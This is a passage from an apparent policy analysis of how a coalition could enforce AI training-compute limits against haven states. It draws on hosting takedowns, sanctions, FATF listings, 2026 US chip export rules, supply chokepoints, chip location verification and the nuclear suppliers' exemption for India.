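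McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers ran botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), the botnets controlled from McColo sent more than 75 percent of the world's spam. In November 2008 the network operators that linked McColo to the rest of the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what it was hosting.

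After McColo lost its connection, Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent. Others reported falls of 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from people who counted only messages that had already passed a filter. McColo then reconnected for a few hours through another operator, Telia, and McColo's botnets started sending spam again until Telia cancelled the link. This is good evidence that the disconnection caused the fall.

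Spam began to increase again after two weeks and was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009, four months after the disconnection, according to Google's figures. eWeek reported that another company, MessageLabs, dated the recovery to February. The computers were still infected, so the spammers only had to set up new control servers. Google's security staff thought the spammers had also changed their methods to avoid another such disruption.

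If spam fell by 60 percent and then recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about five weeks' worth of spam. That is a good result for a few operators simply ceasing to carry one company's traffic. But delaying a prohibited training run by four months would achieve much less, because the developer could still finish the model.

### The raid on CyberBunker

In September 2019 German police raided CyberBunker, a data centre in a former NATO bunker in the town of Traben-Trarbach. According to DW, more than 600 officers took part in the raid on the bunker, which went five floors underground. Its hundreds of servers hosted drug markets and other criminal sites.

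The raid closed the site, but only after a five-year police investigation. Krebs on Security (2019) noted that police had already shut down an earlier bunker-based hosting business run by at least two of the accused. That shutdown evidently did not deter them from opening another.

Prosecutors then had trouble tying the hosts to their customers' crimes. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted all eight defendants of forming and belonging to a criminal organisation, and sentenced the main defendant to five years and nine months in prison. But it acquitted them of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes that customers had allegedly committed, according to Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021). Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions in 2023, according to crypto.news' *Cyberbunker leaders face prison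 as appeal falls flat* (2023). The manager of an AI data centre could likewise avoid liability by claiming not to know what a tenant was training, unless the law made it an offence to rent out large amounts of compute without checking.

### Sanctions on Russian hosts

In 2025 Western governments turned to sanctions against hosts in Russia, which they could not raid. The sanctions freeze a company's assets in the countries that impose them and forbid people there to do business with it. In November the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land, whose servers allegedly supported ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. eSecurity Planet's *Allies Sanction Russian Network Behind Major Cyberattacks* (2025) counts this as the third major action of the year against Russian bulletproof hosts, after those against Zservers and Aeza Group.

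Officials accused Aeza of evading earlier sanctions by changing its brand and moving its infrastructure to front companies, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. One of these companies was Hypercore, which the United States sanctioned in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK, US and Australia Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hoster Media Land* reports that Hypercore was registered in Britain, which was one of the countries trying to isolate Aeza.

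This account comes from the governments that imposed the sanctions, and it does not show that the sanctions failed altogether. A host that has to rename itself and find new suppliers probably pays more and loses some customers. Any resulting fall in ransomware attacks is much harder to establish than the drop in spam after McColo, because victims often keep attacks quiet and gangs can rent servers elsewhere. The sanctions also targeted the companies and their managers and did almost no harm to the Russian government, so they gave it little reason to close the hosts down.

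### Myanmar's scam compounds

The FATF has put pressure on a whole state, Myanmar, where online crime flourishes. The country has many scam compounds, which are guarded sites where workers, often forced by traffickers, defraud strangers over the internet. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that compounds worldwide cause losses of tens of billions of dollars a year, as reported in ANI's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

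The FATF blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022 because the government had not dealt with most of its action plan 13 months after the deadline. The plan covers money laundering in general. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (June 2026) raises the scams as an additional concern and says Myanmar will stay on the list until it completes the plan. Myanmar could therefore leave the list with some scam compounds still running, although the plan does require it to investigate laundering in line with its risks, and scams are among the largest of those risks.

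In October 2026 the FATF issued a stronger statement on the scams and set a February 2027 deadline for countermeasures. Earlier deadlines had already passed. The FATF's October 2025 statement, which Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2025) reproduced, set one for February 2026, and its June 2026 statement set another for October. The FATF had a reason to wait, because it had threatened to act only if Myanmar made no further progress, and in June it found that the authorities were using financial intelligence more and seizing more criminal assets. It also found that the scams remained extensive, nearly four years after the black-listing. A government can apparently avoid countermeasures by making modest improvements that leave most of the compounds open.

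Myanmar's government may not be able to close many of the scam centres. The country has been in a civil war since the military seized power in 2021, and militias aligned with the government run some of the centres, according to *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026). Blacklisting might persuade the government to use what influence it has over allied militias, but it may need their soldiers more than it needs foreign banks. Where its enemies hold territory, blacklisting punishes the government for scam centres it cannot close.

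Tougher countermeasures would not solve this problem, because the compounds can launder their income through cryptocurrency, shell companies and other people's bank accounts. The compounds are also cheap to set up and quick to relocate, according to AMLP Forum's summary of research on scam centres. Tougher countermeasures would, however, make payments harder for Myanmar's banks and ordinary businesses.

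A listing can still be useful outside Myanmar, because it signals that foreign banks should check payments connected with the country more closely. They have to do this quickly, because stolen money in Thailand can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened, according to Thomson. The United States has also tried negotiation, holding direct talks with Myanmar's government in September 2026 that focused on shutting the compounds.

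A large AI cluster is less likely to be on land that the host government does not control. A militia can guard a building full of people with phones and laptops, but it would struggle to pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips and power them through a war. The harder case for AI is probably a government that could close the site but needs its owner's goodwill.

### From a rack of servers to an AI cluster

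Bulletproof hosts are hard to suppress largely because their equipment is small and ordinary. The table compares a rack of ordinary servers with the 100 MW AI data centre discussed earlier. The rack's figures are based on a rough assumption of 40 servers, each costing $10,000 and drawing 250 watts.

| | Rack of ordinary servers | Large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 servers in one cabinet | 40,000 to 50,000 AI chips in large buildings |
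| Power | 10 kilowatts | 100 megawatts |
| Cost | $400,000 | $4.4 billion |
| Visibility | Fits in an office or a bunker | Needs a major power supply and cooling plant |
| Time to replace elsewhere | Days or weeks | A year or more, unless another cluster is free |

The cluster uses 10,000 times as much power as the rack and costs 11,000 times as much. Even 400 servers of this kind, roughly CyberBunker's scale, would draw only a thousandth of the cluster's power. A host government might not notice a few racks in a rented room, but it could hardly claim not to know about a site that uses as much electricity as a town. Renaming the operator, as Aeza did, would not hide the building.

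A developer that loses a cluster does not have to restart training from the beginning, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest copy wherever enough suitable chips are available. The length of the delay therefore depends on who controls the supply of chips.

Disconnection would also work less well against an AI cluster than it did against McColo. A server that controls a botnet is useless without the internet, but a cluster can keep training on data it already holds. Cutting its connection would stop it from serving customers abroad and make the training run harder to manage remotely, but might not end the run.

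These differences shrink if the agreement sets a low limit on training. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 AI chips. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, one rack would take about 11 years to reach PauseAI's proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP, but only 40 days to reach Bilge's limit of 10^23. The rack needs special cooling and over ten times the power of an ordinary one, but it fits in a small building. Under Bilge's limit, inspectors would be looking for equipment almost as easy to hide and move as a bulletproof host's.

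## How much leverage do AI chips give?

A state can write its own laws and generate power from its own gas, but almost every state has to import its AI chips. A coalition that controlled the supply could refuse to sell to a haven without waiting for banks or investors to react to a list of havens. The effect would depend on how many chips the haven already had and who else would sell to it.

### Who makes an AI chip

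Most AI chips begin with a design company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factory. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer and uses light to print the pattern of each layer, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In the last stage, packaging, a company mounts the processor and the memory side by side on one base.

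| Stage | Leading supplier and rough share | Other suppliers | Governments best placed to stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, about 80% of AI chip sales | AMD, Google, Huawei | United States |
| Lithography | ASML, all EUV machines | Nikon and Canon, for older methods | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced chips | Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Taiwan, United States |
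| HBM | SK Hynix, about half | Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, most AI chips | ASE, Amkor, Intel | Taiwan, United States |

These shares are approximate and change from year to year, but they are consistent with the United Nations panel's finding that single firms hold 80% or more of the market at several stages. Analysts call such a stage a chokepoint because the few firms or states that control it can deny the product to everyone else.

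Refusing to sell finished chips to a haven would affect it directly, since it could neither expand nor replace broken chips. A state with one data centre would not build a chip factory, so refusing lithography machines would work indirectly, by holding back other suppliers, mainly Chinese ones, that might sell chips to the haven.

The United States could block most sales of finished chips by itself. Its export rules apply to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, and National Law Review (2026) notes that such a chip stays under the rules after another company builds it into a server abroad. The United States has less control over the machines that make chips. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a bill, the MATCH Act, that would extend American controls to allies' chipmaking equipment unless the allies adopted matching ones. The bill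 suggests that the allies have not yet agreed to do so.

### The American rule of November 2026

The nearest working example of denying chips to pressure host states is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the rule. The United States adopted it alone and aimed it at China. It does not enforce an international agreement or limit what American or Malaysian developers may train.

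The rule addresses a gap in earlier controls that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not lawfully buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

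The rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This is much faster than an FATF listing but gives the country less chance to defend itself.

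The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Exports there need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that BIS will review applications for the UAE with a presumption of approval, under a policy that builds on a July 2026 rule giving the country favourable treatment. BIS decides case by case for the five named countries. A government's access to chips therefore seems to depend on its relationship with Washington as well as on the risk that chips will leak from its territory.

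A separate control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Sites that pool their computing count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the control by splitting a cluster between buildings.

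This control also makes suppliers responsible for finding out who rents the chips. They have to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. Chip sellers therefore have a legal reason to avoid secretive data centres.

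### How many chips make 12 million units?

National Law Review explains the unit, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula counts this as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives how many of those chips reach the threshold.

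| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A 100 MW site with 40,000 B200 chips would have about 120 times the threshold. But 757 H100 chips, just below the threshold, would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit Trager and colleagues propose, in about 38 days at the rate used earlier (4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip). They would reach PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. A coalition that used the American threshold would therefore miss data centres that could break some of the proposed treaty limits within weeks.

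### What a coalition would have to change

Whether the American rule requires a licence depends on who the customer is. A Chinese company that rents a large cluster in Malaysia can trigger the requirement even if it only runs a harmless model, while an American company can train any model on the same chips, however dangerous, without triggering it. A coalition enforcing a training limit would need a licence condition on the computation itself, whoever ordered it.

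The rule also exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent from the licence requirement for the five countries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* notes that the exemption covers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. It may make enforcement easier, because American courts can reach these companies, but it also gives them an advantage over local cloud companies, which a host government could reasonably see as protection for American business. The exemption does not extend to large rentals to Chinese firms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle. The data-centre control would still apply to the sale of chips for such a lease, even though Oracle is American.

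The rule's threat to governments may be its most useful part for an AI coalition. BIS says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. When deciding on licences for the five countries, it also considers how well each country controls its own exports and works with BIS on enforcement. This gives governments a reason to improve their laws, though it is much vaguer than an FATF action plan.

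### The tiered rule that never took effect

The November rule rescinded BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The earlier rule divided the world into three tiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, close allies such as the United Kingdom and Canada faced few controls, a middle group could import limited quantities without a specific licence, and the last group could import none. A customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

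In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It took another 18 months to replace it. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that during this gap, data centre capacity spread in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent it. An AI coalition would face the same danger while it negotiated, because a would-be haven could stockpile chips before any restrictions began.

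In March 2026 the administration was considering another plan, which would have required buyers of 200,000 or more top-end chips to invest in American data centres and possibly accept inspections, according to Tom's Hardware. The inspections could have helped to enforce a training limit, but the investment would mainly have benefited the American economy. A state that controls a chokepoint can attach whatever conditions it likes, and other coalition members might resent it using their agreement to obtain such benefits.

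### How the named states responded

Singapore responded within a day of the announcement. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used Singapore to evade them. A day later the two governments announced that they would work on practical arrangements to let trusted Singaporean users keep their access to American technology.

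Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply, though he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing. Investors reacted before BIS had time to refuse many licences. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that shares in two Malaysian data centre builders fell nearly 20 percent the next day. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so its government has a strong reason to maintain access to the chips.

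These responses came much faster than the legal reforms that followed FATF listing, but they were much smaller. Neither government promised to ban Chinese customers or to pass a new law. Singapore's offer was a small step, since it had already allowed American officials to carry out an on-site check in June 2025. Both countries also want more chips for lawful work. A haven that had bought all the chips it needed, or whose only customers were barred developers, would have less reason to cooperate.

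China condemned the rule, which targets Chinese companies. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry warned of damage to semiconductor supply chains and suggested that Beijing might retaliate. Retaliation would hurt the United States and perhaps its suppliers, and a coalition would have to consider this before denying chips to a haven with a powerful ally.

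### Chips the haven already has

Export controls are better at stopping new chips from arriving than at stopping installed ones from running. Earlier in 2026 BIS said it would enforce licence requirements on sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The November rule goes further by requiring operators to get permission before they start renting a large volume of installed computing to Chinese companies. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The stated penalty for ignoring the deadline is restrictions on future exports, which is a serious threat only to operators that want more chips.

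A simple example shows how slowly a cut-off would work on its own. Suppose a haven has 40,000 chips, which cost $3 billion, when the coalition stops all supplies. Each year, 10% of the working chips fail, and the operator can't replace them. The operator writes off the $3 billion evenly over four years. Better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equally capable model every year. The failure rate and the pace of algorithmic progress are assumptions.

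| Years after supply stops | Working chips | Book value | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Compute adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | $3.00 billion | 7.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 36,000 | $2.25 billion | 8.0 | 180 |
| 2 | 32,400 | $1.50 billion | 8.9 | 324 |
| 3 | 29,160 | $0.75 billion | 9.9 | 583 |
| 4 | 26,244 | $0 | 11.0 | 1,050 |

The last column shows the share of chips still working times the gain from algorithms, scaled to start at 100. After one year, for example, 90 percent of the chips still work and each operation achieves twice as much, so the figure is 0.9 × 2 × 100 = 180.

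After four years the chips are fully depreciated, and lawful customers may have moved to newer ones, but the haven can still reach the limit of 10^25 FLOP in 11 days. If it got the new algorithms, it could also train a much more capable model than it could when supplies stopped. Even if 30 percent of the chips failed each year, perhaps because the coalition also denied spare parts and repairs, the remaining chips, about 9,600, would reach the limit in 30 days.

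A haven denied new chips would fall behind quickly if developers elsewhere kept doubling their training compute every six months. A site that matched the leaders at the start would have less than 0.4 percent of their compute after four years. But an effective agreement would slow those developers too, so the haven's old chips would keep more of their relative value. Denying chips would then do more harm to a state hoping to build an AI industry than to one hosting a single forbidden project.

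Miotti and Wasil propose regular reviews of the training limit, which could keep the rule current as algorithms improve but would not remove any chips from the haven. The coalition therefore has its best chance to use its control of supply before a large cluster is complete, while the host still needs deliveries.

### Other sources of chips

A haven that can't get American chips might buy Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware puts China's total supply of domestic AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about 1.6 million from Huawei and roughly a million made overseas. Chinese demand far exceeds five million, so a haven would have to compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. But supply could more than double in 2027. If it does, the coalition's power to deny chips could weaken within a few years unless China joins the agreement.

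The coalition could slow this growth by restricting chip manufacturing. The November rule makes it harder for foreign foundries to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, which could affect the million chips made overseas. Controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory would constrain the factories inside China. These measures would take years to take full effect, but they may preserve more of the coalition's leverage than refusing sales to one small state would.

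Some buyers also get smuggled American chips. Governments start from sales records, which can be a poor guide to where chips go. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1 percent of the chips, and Wong says most of the rest went directly to other countries. This is usually ordinary trade, but it makes illegal shipments harder to notice. *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (News, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers put the labels of real servers on dummy machines to hide where the real servers had gone. In November, the United States also blacklisted the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed over alleged diversion to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

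Smuggled chips can be very expensive. A rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in one month, nearly five times as much. At that markup, the hardware for the 100 MW site in the earlier example would cost $14 billion instead of $3 billion. If the operator wrote the hardware off over four years and other costs stayed the same, the site's annual costs would be about $3.7 billion. To break even, the operator would have to charge barred customers nearly four times the long-contract price. A single press report from a market with unusual demand is weak evidence of what a haven would pay. But it suggests that even leaky controls could make a large haven unprofitable, though they would do less to stop a government that wanted the model badly enough to pay.

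Developers can also get around controls by renting chips. After the White House statement about Thailand, Moonshot discussed renting at least 8,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Europe, according to one source cited by Tom's Hardware. Those talks concerned running models for users, but they resemble the way bank deposits move between tax havens. The control on data centres worldwide should therefore matter more than the list of five countries, because it applies wherever the customer goes next.

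The seller may also change its mind. In January 2026, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to figures released by a House committee, the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The United States restricted rentals to Chinese companies in the same year that it licensed direct sales to them.

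The administration also disagreed internally about the new restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher ones. On the day of the announcement, President Trump defended Lutnick and said he had been trying to avoid damaging relations with China. A haven might reasonably hope that commercial or diplomatic interests would reopen the supply of chips. If the coalition depended on one country for its leverage, a policy change there could end that leverage.

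### What location verification would add

Location verification would help the coalition find chips that had moved since they were sold. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee has also passed, would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia already requires Southeast Asian cloud companies to use its tracking software if they want to become official partners.

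One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that identifies it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method depends on how well the chip protects its key, because someone who extracts the key can use it to answer from another device near the server.

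Regular checks would let the coalition estimate how many chips each state held and notice when a large number disappeared. If 5,000 chips sold to a company in Malaysia stopped responding to checks in the same week, the coalition could ask to see them and withhold the company's next delivery until it had. A haven could disconnect its chips from the network, but the missed checks would alert the coalition. The checks would not detect chips from suppliers outside the system.

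Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. A chip in a Thai data centre would report the same position whether it was checking payments for a bank or training Kimi K3. The coalition would still need customer records, inspections or some way to measure the work the chips were doing.

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless its seller regularly renewed an authorisation. This would give the coalition power over chips already installed, which neither export licences nor location checks provide. But lawful buyers would have to trust the coalition not to switch off their data centres in an unrelated dispute, and a government that did not trust it would have another reason to buy from China.

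## Did nuclear export conditions bind states outside the treaty?

Governments have refused for decades to sell nuclear reactors and fuel to states that will not accept inspection. Their hardest case was India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the rules are based. In 1992 the supplier states required India to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection as a condition of trade, and in 2008 they dropped this condition for India although it had not met it.

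### A treaty that binds the sellers

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, treats states differently depending on whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons if they joined, but had to promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

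The treaty still restricts what those three can buy, because it binds every supplier that has joined. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially made to process or produce it, unless the material is under IAEA inspection. The article did not define the equipment. According to NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), fifteen supplier states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They also wanted to prevent sellers from winning orders by asking for weaker guarantees. They drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers inspection, and have since revised it many times, most recently in November 2025.

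The Zangger Committee's condition covered only the goods its members sold and the nuclear material used or produced with them. A state outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor from Canada, accept inspections of it, and run a second reactor of its own without inspections.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. According to Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, the test broke India's promise to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in London in 1975. The group included France, an important seller that the NPT did not bind because France had not yet joined it.

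In its first guidelines, published in 1978, the group asked suppliers to be especially careful with enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce bomb material. The United States had also wanted to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, but the suppliers could not agree on this in the 1970s. They then held no regular meetings until 1991.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its export conditions after learning that Iraq, an NPT party, had run a secret weapons programme. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that Iraq had bought industrial goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to make what it could not buy. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the group agreed to control such goods too and to require "full-scope safeguards", meaning that a non-nuclear-weapon state must put all its current and future nuclear activities under IAEA inspection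 before it can receive significant new nuclear supplies. India counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT because it first tested after 1967, so it would have had to open its weapons facilities to inspectors before it could buy a foreign reactor.

The rule had two exceptions. Suppliers could honour contracts signed by 3 April 1992, and they could sell what an existing plant needed to run safely. Russia used the safety exception to sell India fuel.

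The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes itself as a voluntary association with no treaty, secretariat or general budget. It decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government decides on its own export licences. But if one has refused the sale of a dual-use item (one that also has non-nuclear uses), the others should consult it before approving a sale of that item themselves. This protects a government that refuses a sale from being undercut by a less careful one.

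The full-scope condition did not persuade India to open its weapons facilities. India went on building its own reactors and tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. But the lack of foreign uranium restricted its electricity supply. India has little good uranium ore, and by 2008 its nuclear power stations were running at about half their capacity, mainly because they were short of fuel. India put up with the effects of the refusal to trade for many years to keep its weapons programme.

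### How India got its exemption

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to pursue full civil nuclear co-operation. The United States would try to lift the restrictions on trade, and India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspection. Under the plan India published in 2006, inspectors would have access to 14 of its 22 power reactors in operation or under construction. India would decide whether each future reactor was civil or military.

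In December 2006 the US Congress passed the Hyde Act, which allowed the president to waive parts of American export law for India once he had certified that seven conditions were met. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) lists them. For example, India had to produce a credible plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, and complete the steps required before signing an inspection agreement with the IAEA. The last condition was that the Nuclear Suppliers Group decide by consensus to allow the trade. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement on 1 August 2008, but the agreement did not yet name the facilities it would cover.

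The suppliers met in Vienna later that month but could not agree, and they met again from 4 to 6 September. More than a dozen governments, including China and Japan, had initially tried to block approval, according to Southeast Missourian's *US India nuclear agreement approved by 45 nation group*. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end trade if India tested another weapon and to ban the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India. India insisted on a "clean" exemption.

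The United States put heavy pressure on the holdouts. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reported that the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, made at least two dozen calls in two days. To offer some reassurance, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated on 5 September the country's voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing and its promise to negotiate an "additional protocol", an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers. According to Pacific Forum (2019), the main dispute remaining by the early hours of the third day was whether the text should require co-operation to end automatically after a nuclear test. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted longest. Lewis (2008) reported that China had also worked against the waiver behind the scenes until Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao.

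The 45 members adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed.

The text, published as the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets suppliers sell trigger-list goods to India for use in inspected civil facilities. It bases the new policy on seven steps India had taken or promised, including the separation plan, the additional protocol, controls on its own exports and the moratorium. It does not require India to sign the NPT, stop making bomb material or accept an automatic end to trade after a test. If a member thinks a problem has arisen, the group must meet and consult.

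New Zealand, Japan and Ireland said they expected the exemption to end if India tested a nuclear weapon. But the group decides by consensus, so once it had granted the exemption in September 2008, any member could stop the group from ending it, just as any member could previously have kept the ban in place. If each of the 45 governments had an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a cut-off, the chance that none would object would be 0.95^45, or about 10 percent. Governments do not decide independently, and each can still stop its own sales, but the example shows how hard it is to withdraw an exemption that has no expiry date.

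Congress approved the American agreement with India within a month, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. The Hyde Act's conditions had loosened by then. Bush certified on 10 September that India had filed its list of civil facilities with the IAEA, but an agency spokesperson said eight days later that India had not. Congress avoided the problem by requiring only that the eventual list not differ materially from the plan India had shown its parliament.

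### More inspections, and more uranium

The United States and India argued that India had earned an exemption by opening some reactors to inspection, according to India Environment Portal's *US races to approve nuclear deal with India*. India was not going to give up its weapons, so the realistic alternative to an exemption was that even its civil reactors would stay largely closed to inspectors. In his statement of 6 September 2008, Mukherjee presented the exemption as a way to meet India's energy and development needs.

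Critics replied that India had received the main benefit of the NPT without accepting its main duty. They also warned that imported fuel would help the weapons programme even if none of it went into a bomb. A country that mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and burns 300 in its power stations has 100 left for weapons. If foreign suppliers provide the 300 tonnes for the power stations, it can use all 400 of its own for weapons, even if inspectors confirm that every imported tonne stays in a civil reactor.

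India finished opening the 14 reactors to inspection in 2014, and its additional protocol took effect the same year. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied and already under inspection or due for it, so the deal added eight and left another eight closed to inspectors. The Arms Control Association considered the additional protocol largely symbolic, because India's weapons sector would stay outside inspection whatever powers the inspectors had elsewhere.

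The fuel shortage eased quickly. India bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, among others, and its nuclear power stations were running at about 80 percent of capacity by 2013. New Indian mines also contributed to the recovery.

It is harder to tell whether the waiver led to more weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025. Its estimate for Pakistan, which received no waiver, rose from about 60 to about 170. Since both arsenals roughly tripled, imported uranium was probably not the main reason India's grew. The waiver could still have had an effect, because Pakistan may have built more weapons in response to India's larger potential supply, and India may be storing material it has not yet put into warheads. The critics were right that the waiver gave India the option to build more weapons,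 but little public evidence shows how far India used it.

India has not tested a weapon since 1998, so nobody knows whether the suppliers would stop trading if it did.

### After the first exemption

Suppliers with their own bans gradually gave them up. In 2008, Australia and Japan required full-scope inspection under national policy, and Australian officials indicated that they would not sell India uranium. Australia signed a nuclear agreement with India in 2014, and Japan did so in 2016. Once France and Russia could sell to India, a government that still refused lost business and achieved little.

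The United States did the most to win the waiver but gained few orders from it. Squassoni had warned that American firms would be at a disadvantage, because American law requires exports to stop after a nuclear test unless the president intervenes, while the waiver lets other suppliers continue. India's law on liability for nuclear accidents turned out to be a bigger obstacle. Since the waiver, Russia has begun building more reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, but no American company has completed a reactor in the country.

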